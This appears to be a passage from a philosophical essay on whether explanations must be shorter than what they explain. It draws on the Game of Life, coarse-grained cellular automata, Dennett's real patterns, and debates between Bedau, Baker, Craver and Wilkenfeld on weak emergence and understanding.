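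*Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) describes tracing the mechanism as "crawling the causal web" and calls such explanations incompressible, citing both Chaitin and Wolfram. Bedau means that they are computationally irreducible, not incompressible in Chaitin's sense, a difference his favorite example illustrates.

The example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an infinite grid that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell has eight neighbors. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Here are the first three steps from a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino:

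```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3
....     ....     ..#.     .##.
..##     .###     .##.     .###
.##.     .#..     #..#     #..#
..#.     .##.     .##.     .##.
```

The cell in the middle of the original five has four living neighbors, so it dies at the first step.

Some patterns in the Game of Life grow forever. A glider is a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps producing new gliders. The R pentomino spreads out, throws off gliders and leaves debris, and its shape gives no sign of whether it will ever stop. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. Apart from the gliders that have flown away, the only cells left are in small groups that never change or repeat every two steps, and these fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Simulating that whole region for 1,103 steps would take about six million cell updates.

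Explaining why the growth stops means following every cell through 1,103 steps. The pattern's history is nevertheless highly compressible in Chaitin's sense, since the rule and five starting cells generate all of it. Someone who counts only the rule and those cells will call the explanation short, but Bedau counts the derivation as part of it.

The only evidence that there is no shortcut for the R pentomino is that nobody has found one. Bedau's general argument is better. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can imitate any computer, so by Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, no single method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. This rules out a general shortcut, but particular patterns may still have one.

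In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau holds that a step-by-step derivation sometimes leaves out part of the explanation. The paper compares two patterns that each send out six evenly spaced gliders. One is a jumble of cells that happens to produce them, and following the cells explains everything. The other is a glider gun that fires every 46 steps. Following the cells explains these six gliders too, but it leaves out that guns of many different designs would have produced the same stream, and that this gun would have kept firing even if something had destroyed the first six.

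The gun also makes some things easy to predict. A cell in the path of its gliders is alive for four steps and dead for 42, over and over, so anyone can work out its state a million steps later with one division. Traffic jams are similar. When a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, everyone is late for work, and they would have been late whichever cars had been in front of them. (On Berenstain's revision of the account, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, only large-scale states that are themselves compressible count as weakly emergent.)

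This concession limits what Bedau's examples show. Where there is a robust large-scale pattern, there is also a shorter explanation, which is often more informative than the long one. The requirement that an explanation be shorter than the behavior it explains fails most clearly for accidents, such as the jumble that sent out six gliders. Such accidents have only the long explanation, so anyone who requires a shorter one must say they have no explanation.

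### Growing a pattern

Social scientists have a rule much like Bedau's idea. Joshua Epstein works with agent-based models, programs that simulate many individuals who follow simple rules and affect one another. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it," meaning that to explain a social pattern, researchers have to show how individuals could produce it by interacting.

The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods. Two groups of people live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbors of their own group moves. The groups end up living largely apart, even if everyone would be content to be in a local minority. An observer who saw only the final map might conclude that people want to live in segregated districts.

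The obvious objection is that growing a pattern shows only one way it could arise. A similar map could result if banks refused loans in certain districts, or if the groups had different incomes and houses near one another cost about the same. In biology, the holes Watson proposed in RNA would have put amino acids in order, but cells don't have them. Epstein accepts this objection. He holds that growing a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for explaining it, so researchers still have to check the rules they gave the individuals against real people. For Schelling's model, Bedau suggests checking whether people know the social class of their immediate neighbors.

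The claim that growing a pattern is necessary to explain it is harder to defend. In a variant of the Game of Life that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbor is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell must therefore become a square that gains one cell on each side at every step. After 1,000 steps the square is 2,001 cells wide and contains 4,004,001 living cells. This argument explains the number without a simulation. Epstein could correctly reply that it describes how the square grows, but if that counts as growing the pattern, then growing a pattern doesn't require a simulation, and a short proof is enough whenever someone can find one.

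### Baker's criticism

Bedau's definition depends on a clear distinction between simulating a system and reasoning about it in some other way. In 2010 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that this distinction is hard to draw, even for the R pentomino. A computer can run the pattern for 1,103 steps, but no finite run can show that it will never grow again. To show that, someone has to use ordinary mathematical reasoning to recognize that the remaining pieces either stay as they are or repeat. If weakly emergent behavior must be derived entirely by simulation, then Bedau's main example isn't weakly emergent.

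The obvious repair is to say that simulation must be an indispensable part of the derivation. Baker considers this reply but has another problem for the definition, a derivation with two premises:

- The starting pattern is an R pentomino.
- If the starting pattern is an R pentomino, growth stops.

It follows that growth stops, and the argument contains no simulation. One could object that people know the second premise only because somebody ran the pattern, or that the argument is useless for any other pattern. A similar difficulty led Zwirn and Delahaye to apply computational irreducibility only to whole processes, not to single outputs. Bedau's definition needs the same restriction, which makes it harder to claim that the explanation of a particular fact can't be shortened.

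Baker also points out that what counts as a full simulation depends on how someone divides a system into parts and time into steps. The rules of the Game of Life define its cells and steps, but a hurricane has no such built-in divisions. Bedau can accept much of this, because he allows for degrees of weak emergence and never claimed the boundary was sharp. Some derivations need far more steps than others, even if no line separates simulations from the rest.

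Bedau and Baker disagree most deeply about the glider gun. Bedau thinks that following the cells explains the stream of gliders but leaves something out. Baker thinks it doesn't explain the stream, and that people can use it only to predict what will happen. If Baker is right, many of Bedau's long derivations aren't explanations, so they don't count against the length requirement. But Baker assumes that each phenomenon has a single best explanation, which neither Craver nor Woodward would accept. For Craver, the cells that make up the gun are relevant if someone wants to know why a glider appeared at this step rather than the next.

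### Mechanisms whose behavior has to be computed

Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen think mechanists should combine descriptions of parts with computed dynamics. People can follow how the sodium channel works in their heads because one step leads to the next. But when a mechanism feeds back on itself, a diagram of the parts often isn't enough to tell what it will do.

One of their examples is the daily clock of the fruit fly. A gene called *period* directs cells to make a protein, and the protein then slows the activity of the gene. As the protein breaks down, the gene recovers and the cycle starts again. This sounds like an explanation of a 24-hour rhythm, but the same loop could also settle at a constant level. A simple equation shows the difficulty. Let *x* be how far the amount of protein is above or below its balance point, and suppose that

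d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *τ*),

where *k* is the strength of the feedback and *τ* is the delay before it takes effect. If *kτ* is below π/2, or about 1.57, any disturbance dies away. If it is above π/2, the swings get larger until something outside the equation limits them. With a delay of six hours, a feedback strength of 0.2 per hour gives 1.2 and no lasting rhythm, while 0.3 per hour gives 1.8 and growing swings. Exactly at the boundary, the cycle lasts four times the delay, so a delay of six hours gives a 24-hour day. The diagram is the same in every case.

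Real cells are more complicated than this. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter published a model of the fly's clock with five equations, and ran it on a computer to show that the loop could keep a steady rhythm of about 24 hours. Before that, biologists had a list of parts and a plausible story, but didn't know whether such parts could produce that rhythm.

### What a simulation adds to watching

A simulation that did everything a system does would be as complicated as the system, and anyone puzzled by one would be puzzled by the other. In the Game of Life, the simulation and the system are the same thing, since running a pattern on a computer is playing the game. A perfect simulation may therefore seem to explain no more than watching the system does.

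Biologists who have described a mechanism can't tell by looking whether they have missed a part. Baetu, in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that simulations can help test whether an explanation is complete. If a model built only from the known parts and their measured properties reproduces the phenomenon, those parts are probably enough. If it doesn't, something is missing or wrong. Watching the real system can't provide this test, because it contains all of its parts, including the undiscovered ones.

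A simulation also lets people intervene in ways that are impossible in the original system. Bedau reports experiments on a model of evolution by the physicist Norman Packard, in which simple organisms search a grid for food. Their genes determine how they react to their surroundings, and an extra gene sets how often an organism's offspring mutate. Over many generations, the mutation rate fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When the researchers switched off natural selection on that gene, the rate drifted randomly. They suspected that evolution was striking a balance between keeping strategies that worked and trying new ones.

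To test this, they scrambled the genes for behavior in every living organism at step 333,333. The organisms then had no behavior worth preserving, and the mutation rate rose sharply. As the population learned to find food again, the rate fell back to its earlier level. Nobody could do this to a wild population, and watching the original run would have given little reason to prefer the balance hypothesis to its rivals. The hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, but testing it required running the whole model.

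These benefits don't require copying everything. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that a simulation meant to explain should contain only causally relevant details. He applies this to Blue Brain, a detailed simulation of a small piece of cortex, and to Spaun, a simpler model that performs eight different tasks. A team that copied every connection in a brain without knowing which ones mattered would still have to experiment on the copy to find out why it behaved as it did, although the copy would be easier to stop, restart and take apart than the brain itself.

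## What the explanation has to be shorter than

Someone who asks about a brain might want to know why one cell fired, why a patient's hands shake or how the whole organ works. These questions are about different things, so the requirement that an explanation be shorter than what it explains may hold for some of them and fail for others.

### One event

The color of the cell in the millionth row of Rule 30's center column is one bit. Specifying the rule takes eight bits and the row number another 20, so even the best explanation of the color is longer than the color itself. The same is true of any yes-or-no outcome. Whether a bridge fell is one bit, and any sentence explaining that its steel had rusted is longer than that.

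Taken literally, the length requirement implies that no yes-or-no outcome has an explanation. Wilkenfeld avoids this result by only ranking how well people understand an event, but Chaitin's stricter thesis can't avoid it.

The number of bits in the fall of a bridge depends on the alternatives someone has in mind, even though the fall has many details, such as when it happened and which girders broke. Asking why the bridge fell that day instead of standing involves one bit. Asking why it fell at 6:05 in the evening and not at any other minute of the day involves 1,440 possibilities, or about 10.5 bits.

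Naming the event doesn't get around this. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) imagines labeling six pictures A to F and describing a picture by sending its letter. One letter is enough to pick out one of six pictures, but in a system that can name every possible picture, some names have to be as long as the pictures.

A more promising fix is to count only what an explanation adds to what people already know. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of *x* given *y*, written K(*x* | *y*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. An engineer who knows mechanics and the design of the bridge needs to hear only that a certain bolt had rusted through, so it would be unfair to count all of mechanics as part of that explanation.

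Background knowledge doesn't make the explanandum any longer. Whatever the engineer knows, "it fell" takes at most one bit, which is still less than the sentence about the bolt. If we let the background shorten the explanation but ignore its effect on the explanandum, the requirement becomes too easy to meet, because anyone with an encyclopedia as background could explain everything in it without adding anything.

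Rare events seem to leave more room. In a code that fits people's expectations, an event of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a collapse with a chance of one in a million takes about 20. A common cause would take fewer bits than that. But a common cause usually leaves open whether the rare effect follows, and the description has to settle this too. If *C* is the cause and *E* the event, the two parts together take

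log₂(1/P(*C*)) + log₂(1/P(*E* | *C*)) = log₂(1/P(*C* and *E*)) ≥ log₂(1/P(*E*)).

The inequality holds because the cause and the event can't occur together more often than the event occurs. Specifying the cause first therefore never shortens the description of a single event.

Suppose that on any evening a house has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going dark because of a blown fuse, and the same chance because of a power cut on its street. Its total chance is about 1 in 512, so reporting "the house is dark" takes nine bits, while reporting "there is a power cut" takes ten. If all 20 houses on the street are dark, reporting them one by one takes 180 bits, but reporting the power cut still takes ten.

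The power cut compresses the record of all 20 houses very well, but it explained the first dark house equally well before anyone looked at the other 19. The reduction in length shows how much the power cut explains beyond that first house.

A defender of the length requirement can answer that nobody explains an event in isolation. The power cut explains the dark house because it is part of a wider account of cables and fuses, and that account is much shorter than all the facts it covers. This is close to Kitcher's view and is probably the best reply available, but a defender who uses it gives up the original claim. The explanation no longer has to be shorter than what it explains. It only has to belong to an account that is shorter than a much larger body of facts, and someone has to decide which facts to include.

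### Three questions about a fair coin

A long explanandum may not have a short explanation either. Suppose someone does 1,000 runs of 1,000 tosses each with a fair coin. Stating the coin's bias still takes four bits.

| What someone wants explained | Bits to write it out | Bits using the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence of one run | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Whether one run has between 450 and 550 heads | 1 | About 4 |
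| The number of heads in each of the 1,000 runs | About 10,000 | About 6,000 |

The exact sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no short explanation. But there is a very good short explanation for why about half came up heads, which is that more than 99.8 percent of all possible sequences have between 450 and 550 heads. A sequence that can't be described in fewer than about 1,000 bits must also have roughly as many heads as tails, because a lopsided sequence has a shorter description. One with 900 heads, for example, takes only about 473 bits to describe.

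This explanation is good, but it isn't shorter than what it explains, because a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit. The fair coin meets the length requirement only when it explains the long list of totals. Those totals cluster around 500, so an efficient code needs about six bits for each instead of ten.

The coin is the same in all three cases. Someone who accepts the length requirement has to say that the coin's fairness explains the list of totals but not why a single run came out roughly even. There seems to be little reason to accept the explanation for the list and reject it for the run.

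### Dennett's bar codes

In the coin example, the person asking chooses between different facts. Dennett argues that people also have to choose how accurately to describe a single set of data.

Dennett's example is a computer program that prints ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. The program then adds random noise, and Dennett printed six pictures with different amounts of it. In one the bars are almost perfect, and in another no reader could tell the dots from pure noise.

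Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if there is a more efficient description of the data than sending it bit by bit, whether or not anyone can find that description. He suggests describing the clearest picture as bars plus a list of the dots that are wrong. Each position among 900 dots takes about ten bits to specify, so this method stops saving bits at around 90 errors. Two of the pictures have 25 percent noise. If that means 225 wrong dots, a good code can still record them in about 730 bits, so describing the picture as bars saves about 170 bits, minus the few needed to state the pattern.

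Sometimes people need every dot of such a picture. At other times, the description "bars with 25 percent noise" is enough, and two pictures with different errors count as the same. People may also ignore the noise altogether.

Two people can also see different patterns in the same dots. Jones expects bars and bets on the next dot accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Both get rich as long as they allow for their errors when they choose odds. Brown might call Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones can reply that Brown's pattern takes much more work to use, and that making more bets with a simpler system may pay just as well. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort people can spare.

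Counting bits would often settle this dispute. If Jones is wrong about one dot in four, his pattern leaves about 730 bits of a picture unspecified, while Brown's leaves about 258. Brown has the shorter description unless his rule is over 470 bits longer than Jones's. But the count doesn't include the work involved, so it doesn't help someone who has to bet within a second.

Recognizing what a pattern is doing can vastly reduce the calculation needed to predict it. Patterns in the Game of Life can imitate any computer, so one of them could play chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10 trillion cells for a pattern that contains such a computer. Someone who recognized the chess game could predict the next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The quick prediction is riskier, since the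 program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine mid-game.

Dennett's own hardest case shows how serious an error this tradeoff can let an interpreter treat as noise. Jones and Brown now interpret a woman named Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their predictions are equally reliable over the long run, but Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Dennett holds that if Brown is right, this doesn't necessarily show that Brown's interpretation was better. Jones can treat his error as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster.

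This may be a fair way to score two systems of prediction, but it dismisses as noise the event that anyone who knew Ella would most want explained. Dennett accepts that more detail might have made the event predictable, but only if we described the underlying machinery instead of beliefs and desires. That description would be far longer, though here it might be worth having.

### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

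Dennett's chess player is imaginary. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested real cellular automata to see how often their large-scale features follow a rule of their own. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a block size *N* and divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a projection, a table that gives each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks a single color.
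3. For every possible group of three neighboring blocks, run the original rule for *N* steps and look up the color of the resulting middle block.
4. Check whether that color depends only on the colors of the three blocks at the start.

If the check passes in every case, the colors define a new rule. Running the new rule for *t* steps gives exactly the same colors as running the old one for *N* × *t* steps and looking up the colors at the end. If the check fails, the researcher has to try another projection or block size.

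Rule 184, for example, is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Black cells are cars, and a car moves one place to the right if the cell ahead is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and colored each pair by its number of cars. The result is a three-color rule in which white is empty road, gray is mostly free-flowing traffic and black is a jam.

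Rule 146 is a harder case because its pattern looks random. A new cell is black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a triple as black only if all three cells were black. The triples then follow Rule 128, in which a new cell is black only if all three cells above it are black.

This can be checked by hand. Three adjacent black cells can come only from five black cells in the row above, because overlapping neighborhoods that include 001 or 100 never produce three black cells in a row. Likewise, five can come only from seven, and seven only from nine, which make up three black triples. So a solid black region loses one cell at each end at every step. This short argument completely explains one feature of a pattern that otherwise looks random.

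The coarse rule is also very limited. A triple is still black after five steps of the rule only if 33 particular cells all started black. In a random starting row, the chance of that is about 1 in 8.6 billion. The rule therefore soon predicts an almost blank picture, which is correct but leaves out everything that makes Rule 146 look random.

Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. These included rules from all four of Wolfram's classes: those that settle into a uniform state, those that form repeating or nested patterns, those that look random, and those that produce structures that move and interact. In the transitions they mapped among the 256 rules, the coarse rule never looked more complex than the original.

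The most striking success is also the least informative. Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can imitate any computer, so no single method can answer every question about its long-term behavior. Yet Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. Rule 110 never produces the five cells 01010, so that block can appear only in the starting row. If that block counts as black and every other block of five counts as white, the coarse picture is white from the first step onward. The reduction therefore predicts only that 01010 never comes back, though that prediction holds forever.

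Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that this might seem trivial and looked for better cases. One was Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 colors and a partly unspecified rule table. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the missing entries so that cells keep their color, and blocks of two cells then reduced to a four-color rule in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity. They also found that they could merge many blocks in Rule 110 without losing anything about its long-term behavior, but that kind of coarse-graining leaves a rule as complex as the original.

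The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. Rule 154 belongs to the class that forms repeating or nested patterns, so the 16 rules don't all look random.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for two-color coarse-grainings with blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven cells allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections, so their program abandons a whole family of projections as soon as one of the entries they share fails. It found 56 coarse-grainings that the earlier two-color search had missed, all with blocks of five or six cells. It still found none for the same 16 rules, and Song and Grochow left open whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all.

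Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they only lacked computing power. The full update table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but a fixed program can generate it from the original eight-bit rule. Larger blocks have tables that are more orderly for their size, and Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that an orderly table is more likely to have a valid projection. In experiments on thousands of random rules, the success rate did rise as the tables became more orderly.

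For Rule 30, this argument is weaker than it looks. Some of the evidence concerns blocks that no previous row can produce, like 01010 in Rule 110, but Rule 30 has no such blocks. Flipping its left input always flips its output, so you can build a previous row for any block one cell at a time from right to left. The other 15 rules have the same property for either the left or right input, so none of the 16 can reduce to Rule 0 at any block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld also tested projections that split the blocks evenly between two colors, with similar results, so a less trivial coarse-graining of Rule 30 may still be found.

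The same property explains why black and white remain equally likely at every later step of Rule 30 when the starting row is random, since every block has exactly four possible predecessors. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, no one has proved that the center column splits evenly between black and white, which is the subject of one of Wolfram's prize questions. A large-scale fact can therefore be easy to state and still have no known explanation.

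A valid coarse-graining can be almost empty, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the informative ones. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, calls a process emergent if a coarser description expresses it better than a finer one. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, used mutual information, which measures how much information one description gives about another. A blank picture is as short as a description can be, but it scores zero because it gives no information about the original.

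### How exact a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi used the coarse-graining results in a broader argument against giving computational irreducibility too much importance. He argues that irreducibility makes prediction impossible only if predictions must succeed in every case, over unlimited time or with perfect precision.

The requirement that a method succeed in every case comes from the halting problem, which rules out a single method that works for all computations but not several methods that each work for a large group of them.

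Unlimited time is required because computer scientists compare programs by how fast their work grows. A program whose work doubles at every step will eventually do more work than one whose work grows by a fixed amount at every step, but in one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples it does less for about the first ten steps.

Perfect precision matters in problems such as finding the shortest route through 100 towns. By one estimate, an exact solution would take 10⁶² centuries, even if every atom in the universe were used to compute it, but fast methods can find routes that are good enough.

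A shortcut widely thought impossible sometimes exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method that also counts the solutions. OpenAI's algorithm is of no practical use because it still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

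Scientists rarely need perfect predictions, and they score the ones they make. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. Suppose it rains ten days in a row and two forecasters each get six days right. The one who was 60 percent confident every day scores 0.48, and the one who was 90 percent confident scores 0.66. Predictions of general features count as successes too, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that for markets they are often the best anyone can do.

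Tabatabaei Ghomi argues against the view, held by Bedau and others, that a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. If the derivation has to be perfect, nearly everything in nature is emergent, because nobody predicts any physical system perfectly. If an approximate derivation is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way to derive the state.

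This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from irreducibility that a system is unpredictable in every useful sense. But he goes too far when he writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view however one defines it. His example, the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, predicts almost nothing, and Rule 30 has no known coarse-graining.

Grading also helps only when an answer can be partly right, as when a temperature forecast is off by half a degree. A cell of Rule 30 is either black or white. Someone who gives each color a probability of 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.5 on every cell, and nobody knows a method that does better in the center column with much less computation than the full calculation.

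Bedau can make the same point with one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's own examples, a pinball machine. A good player may predict fairly well where the ball will end up. But explaining why the ball passed to the left of a certain pin requires tracing its path from one bounce to the next, because a forecast that it passes to the left 60 percent of the time doesn't explain why it did so this time.

### Whether emergent states must be compressible

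Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, keeps Bedau's condition but thinks it is too broad. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described an automaton that passes only through random states. If the only way to derive its final state is to run the automaton, that state counts as weakly emergent, even though it is just noise. Berenstain therefore adds the requirement that the large-scale state be compressible. Any description shorter than a dot-by-dot record is enough, so only completely random states fail.

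This is Dennett's test for a real pattern, but Berenstain doesn't want the reality of patterns to depend on how much noise people are willing to accept. She borrows two further conditions from James Ladyman and Don Ross. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning it extends to cases nobody has observed. Many curves fit a stock's past prices, but an analyst wants one that will also fit next month's. The pattern must also support generalizations beyond those about its separate parts, so Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower treated as one object don't qualify.

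Berenstain uses Kolmogorov complexity to make compressibility objective, but by that measure any state that a short rule produces from a short starting pattern is compressible, even if it looks like noise. The millionth row of Rule 30 has almost two million cells, but a short program can print it, so it easily passes the test. The new condition excludes noise that came from a random starting state, but not noise that a simple rule produced from a simple start.

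One could exclude such rows by limiting how long the program may run, as in Sunehag's measure of the complexity an observer experiences. But the result would then depend on how much computing the observer can do, a kind of dependence Berenstain wanted to avoid. Requiring projectibility may work better, since nobody has found a pattern in the row that would help predict the next one without applying the rule.

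Berenstain also holds that random states don't call for explanation. That is reasonable for someone who studies how order arises. But even if a hospital found no pattern in a month's deaths, its doctors would still want to know why each patient died.

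## Whether an explanation must fit in a human mind

Working out one cell in the millionth row of Rule 30 takes about a trillion updates, and nobody could read a record of them all. On Bedau's view such a record can be a complete explanation, but on Wilkenfeld's it gives nobody any understanding. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "explanation".

### Explanations as facts in the world

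Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four ways in which people use the word "explain". With the electrical signal in a nerve cell as the example, they are:

- A teacher explains the signal to a class.
- The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane explains the signal.
- Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain the signal.
- A student's mental picture of the mechanism explains the signal. (Craver admits that this one sounds strained, and that most people would say the student understands it.)

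Three of these uses require somebody who speaks, writes or thinks, but the flow of ions produced nerve signals long before anyone knew about it. Craver argues that some phenomena may be too complex for people ever to understand or model, but still have explanations in this sense. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon credits Alberto Coffa with the idea that explanations exist whether or not anyone discovers them, and endorses the same general conception.

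If an explanation is a flow of ions, it has no length in bits, so the length requirement can apply only to a description. Craver holds that a good description includes all and only the factors relevant to the phenomenon, so its length depends on how many there are.

Craver supports this view by imagining a teacher who says that black holes inside the cell produce the nerve signal. The students follow the lecture perfectly and repeat it in the exam, but they still don't understand the signal, because nothing like that happens in cells. Craver concludes that the standard for a good explanation comes from the facts, not from a theory of how minds represent things.

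The story shows that explanations have to be accurate, but not that the ions themselves are an explanation. One could say that an accurate lecture is the explanation and the ions are its subject. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) takes a similar view, holding that people explain with representations, and that what they directly explain is a representation of the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) argues that explanations have to satisfy norms of goodness, which physical things don't aim at. Craver agrees that a flow of ions is neither good nor bad. Both sides therefore evaluate descriptions, and much of their dispute is about what to call an "explanation". The more important question is whether a good description also has to be one that somebody can use.

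In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau considers the charge that long explanations only reflect the limits of human minds. He answers that the complexity lies in the network of causes, not in the observer, and that the limits he means apply to any agent without magical abilities such as infinite storage. This is a good answer where no shortcut exists. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for a particular pattern such as the R pentomino, so a long explanation of it might only reflect people's failure to find a shorter one.

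### Explanations as vehicles of understanding

Hempel wanted to keep understanding out of the theory of explanation because bad explanations can make people feel that they understand, as conspiracy theories often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes two replies. Friedman pointed out that knowledge also involves a state of mind, belief, and few people think that makes knowledge subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished understanding from the feeling of understanding, and argued that people can have either without the other.

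In de Regt's theory, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the evidence and rests on an intelligible theory. A review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes one sufficient condition for intelligibility, which is that scientists can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that squeezing it into a smaller container will make them hit the walls more often, so the pressure will rise. De Regt emphasizes in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that intelligibility also depends on whether scientists have the skills to use a theory fruitfully. A theory that baffles scientists may therefore become intelligible to a later generation.

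By this test, people partly understand Rule 30. Someone who knows the rule can see that flipping the leftmost cell that affects an outcome always flips that outcome, but nobody can see what the center column will do in the same way.

De Regt's conditions may be too easy to meet. The reviewer objects that a story invented to fit the evidence might satisfy them, and notes that for de Regt, a flagpole's shadow explains its height in some contexts. Craver's lecture on black holes shows why a theory that people can use easily isn't enough.

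Wilkenfeld gives a more direct argument for tying understanding to what fits in a mind. Take something vastly complicated, such as the motion of all the molecules in a hot gas, and call the smallest mental state that is enough for understanding it *R*. Wilkenfeld then poses a dilemma:

1. Either *R* is too complicated for a given person's mind or it isn't.
2. If it isn't, *R* is simpler than the thing it represents.
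3. If it is, *R* can't be what we attribute to that person when we say that he or she understands the gas.

Someone who understands a very complicated thing must have in mind something simpler than the thing itself. For example, we usually say that people understand heat if they know in general how randomly moving molecules produce it, even if they can't recite the theorems of statistical mechanics.

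The argument works, but it covers only things too complicated for a mind to hold, so it doesn't show that understanding a single simple fact requires compression. It also doesn't show that a suitable *R* exists for everything. If the smallest sufficient state is too large for any human mind, no human understands the thing. Craver can accept every step and still hold that the thing has an explanation.

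A mind without human limits is a harder case for the compression view. Salmon asked what explanations would add to the knowledge of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows all the laws of the world and its complete state at one moment, and can calculate everything else. He first answered that they would add knowledge of causes, but later called the question badly put, since the demon would never have a reason to ask why. Wilkenfeld thinks that even God could understand things, because unlimited information includes compressed versions as well as full ones. But a being that could recall every fact at once would have no obvious use for the compressed versions, which suggests that people value compression partly because their memories are limited.

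The philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle resolves much of the conflict. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out, and it has to be small enough to use, however large the area it covers. Similarly, the facts that explain something can be too complicated for anyone to grasp, but whatever a person uses to understand them must be simple enough for that person to grasp.

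Some texts, including many that computers now write, can be stored on a disk but are too large for anyone to hold in mind, so they are hard to place on either side of this distinction. Craver says that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, if it is an explanation at all, would still explain the nerve signal even if for a moment nobody were thinking about it. Wilkenfeld holds that people understand only as much as they can produce from what they carry in their own minds.

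### Computations that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, since no group of humans could examine and justify every step. He uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of having to evaluate methods that exceed human abilities.

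Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition doesn't say which elements are relevant. Suppose a climate simulation calculates a sea-level rise of 0.44 meters. If we count the whole run as one computation, a scientist can easily know its result, so the run isn't opaque. If we count every addition of two numbers, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

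An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't automatically count a process as transparent when every step is accessible. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape. Any single entry on the tape would be easy to read, but Weinberg asks how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in it all.

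Wilkenfeld credits people only with what they can produce from their own minds, so an astrophysicist who can't do the calculations without a computer might seem not to understand exploding stars. Wilkenfeld replies that such scientists understand at least three things: what kind of result the theory should give, enough of the theory to use the computer, and what earlier calculations showed. Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of supernova largely because he remembers running calculations on it, even though he couldn't repeat every step unaided. We would also usually say that a scientist still understands a phenomenon when the computer has just frozen.

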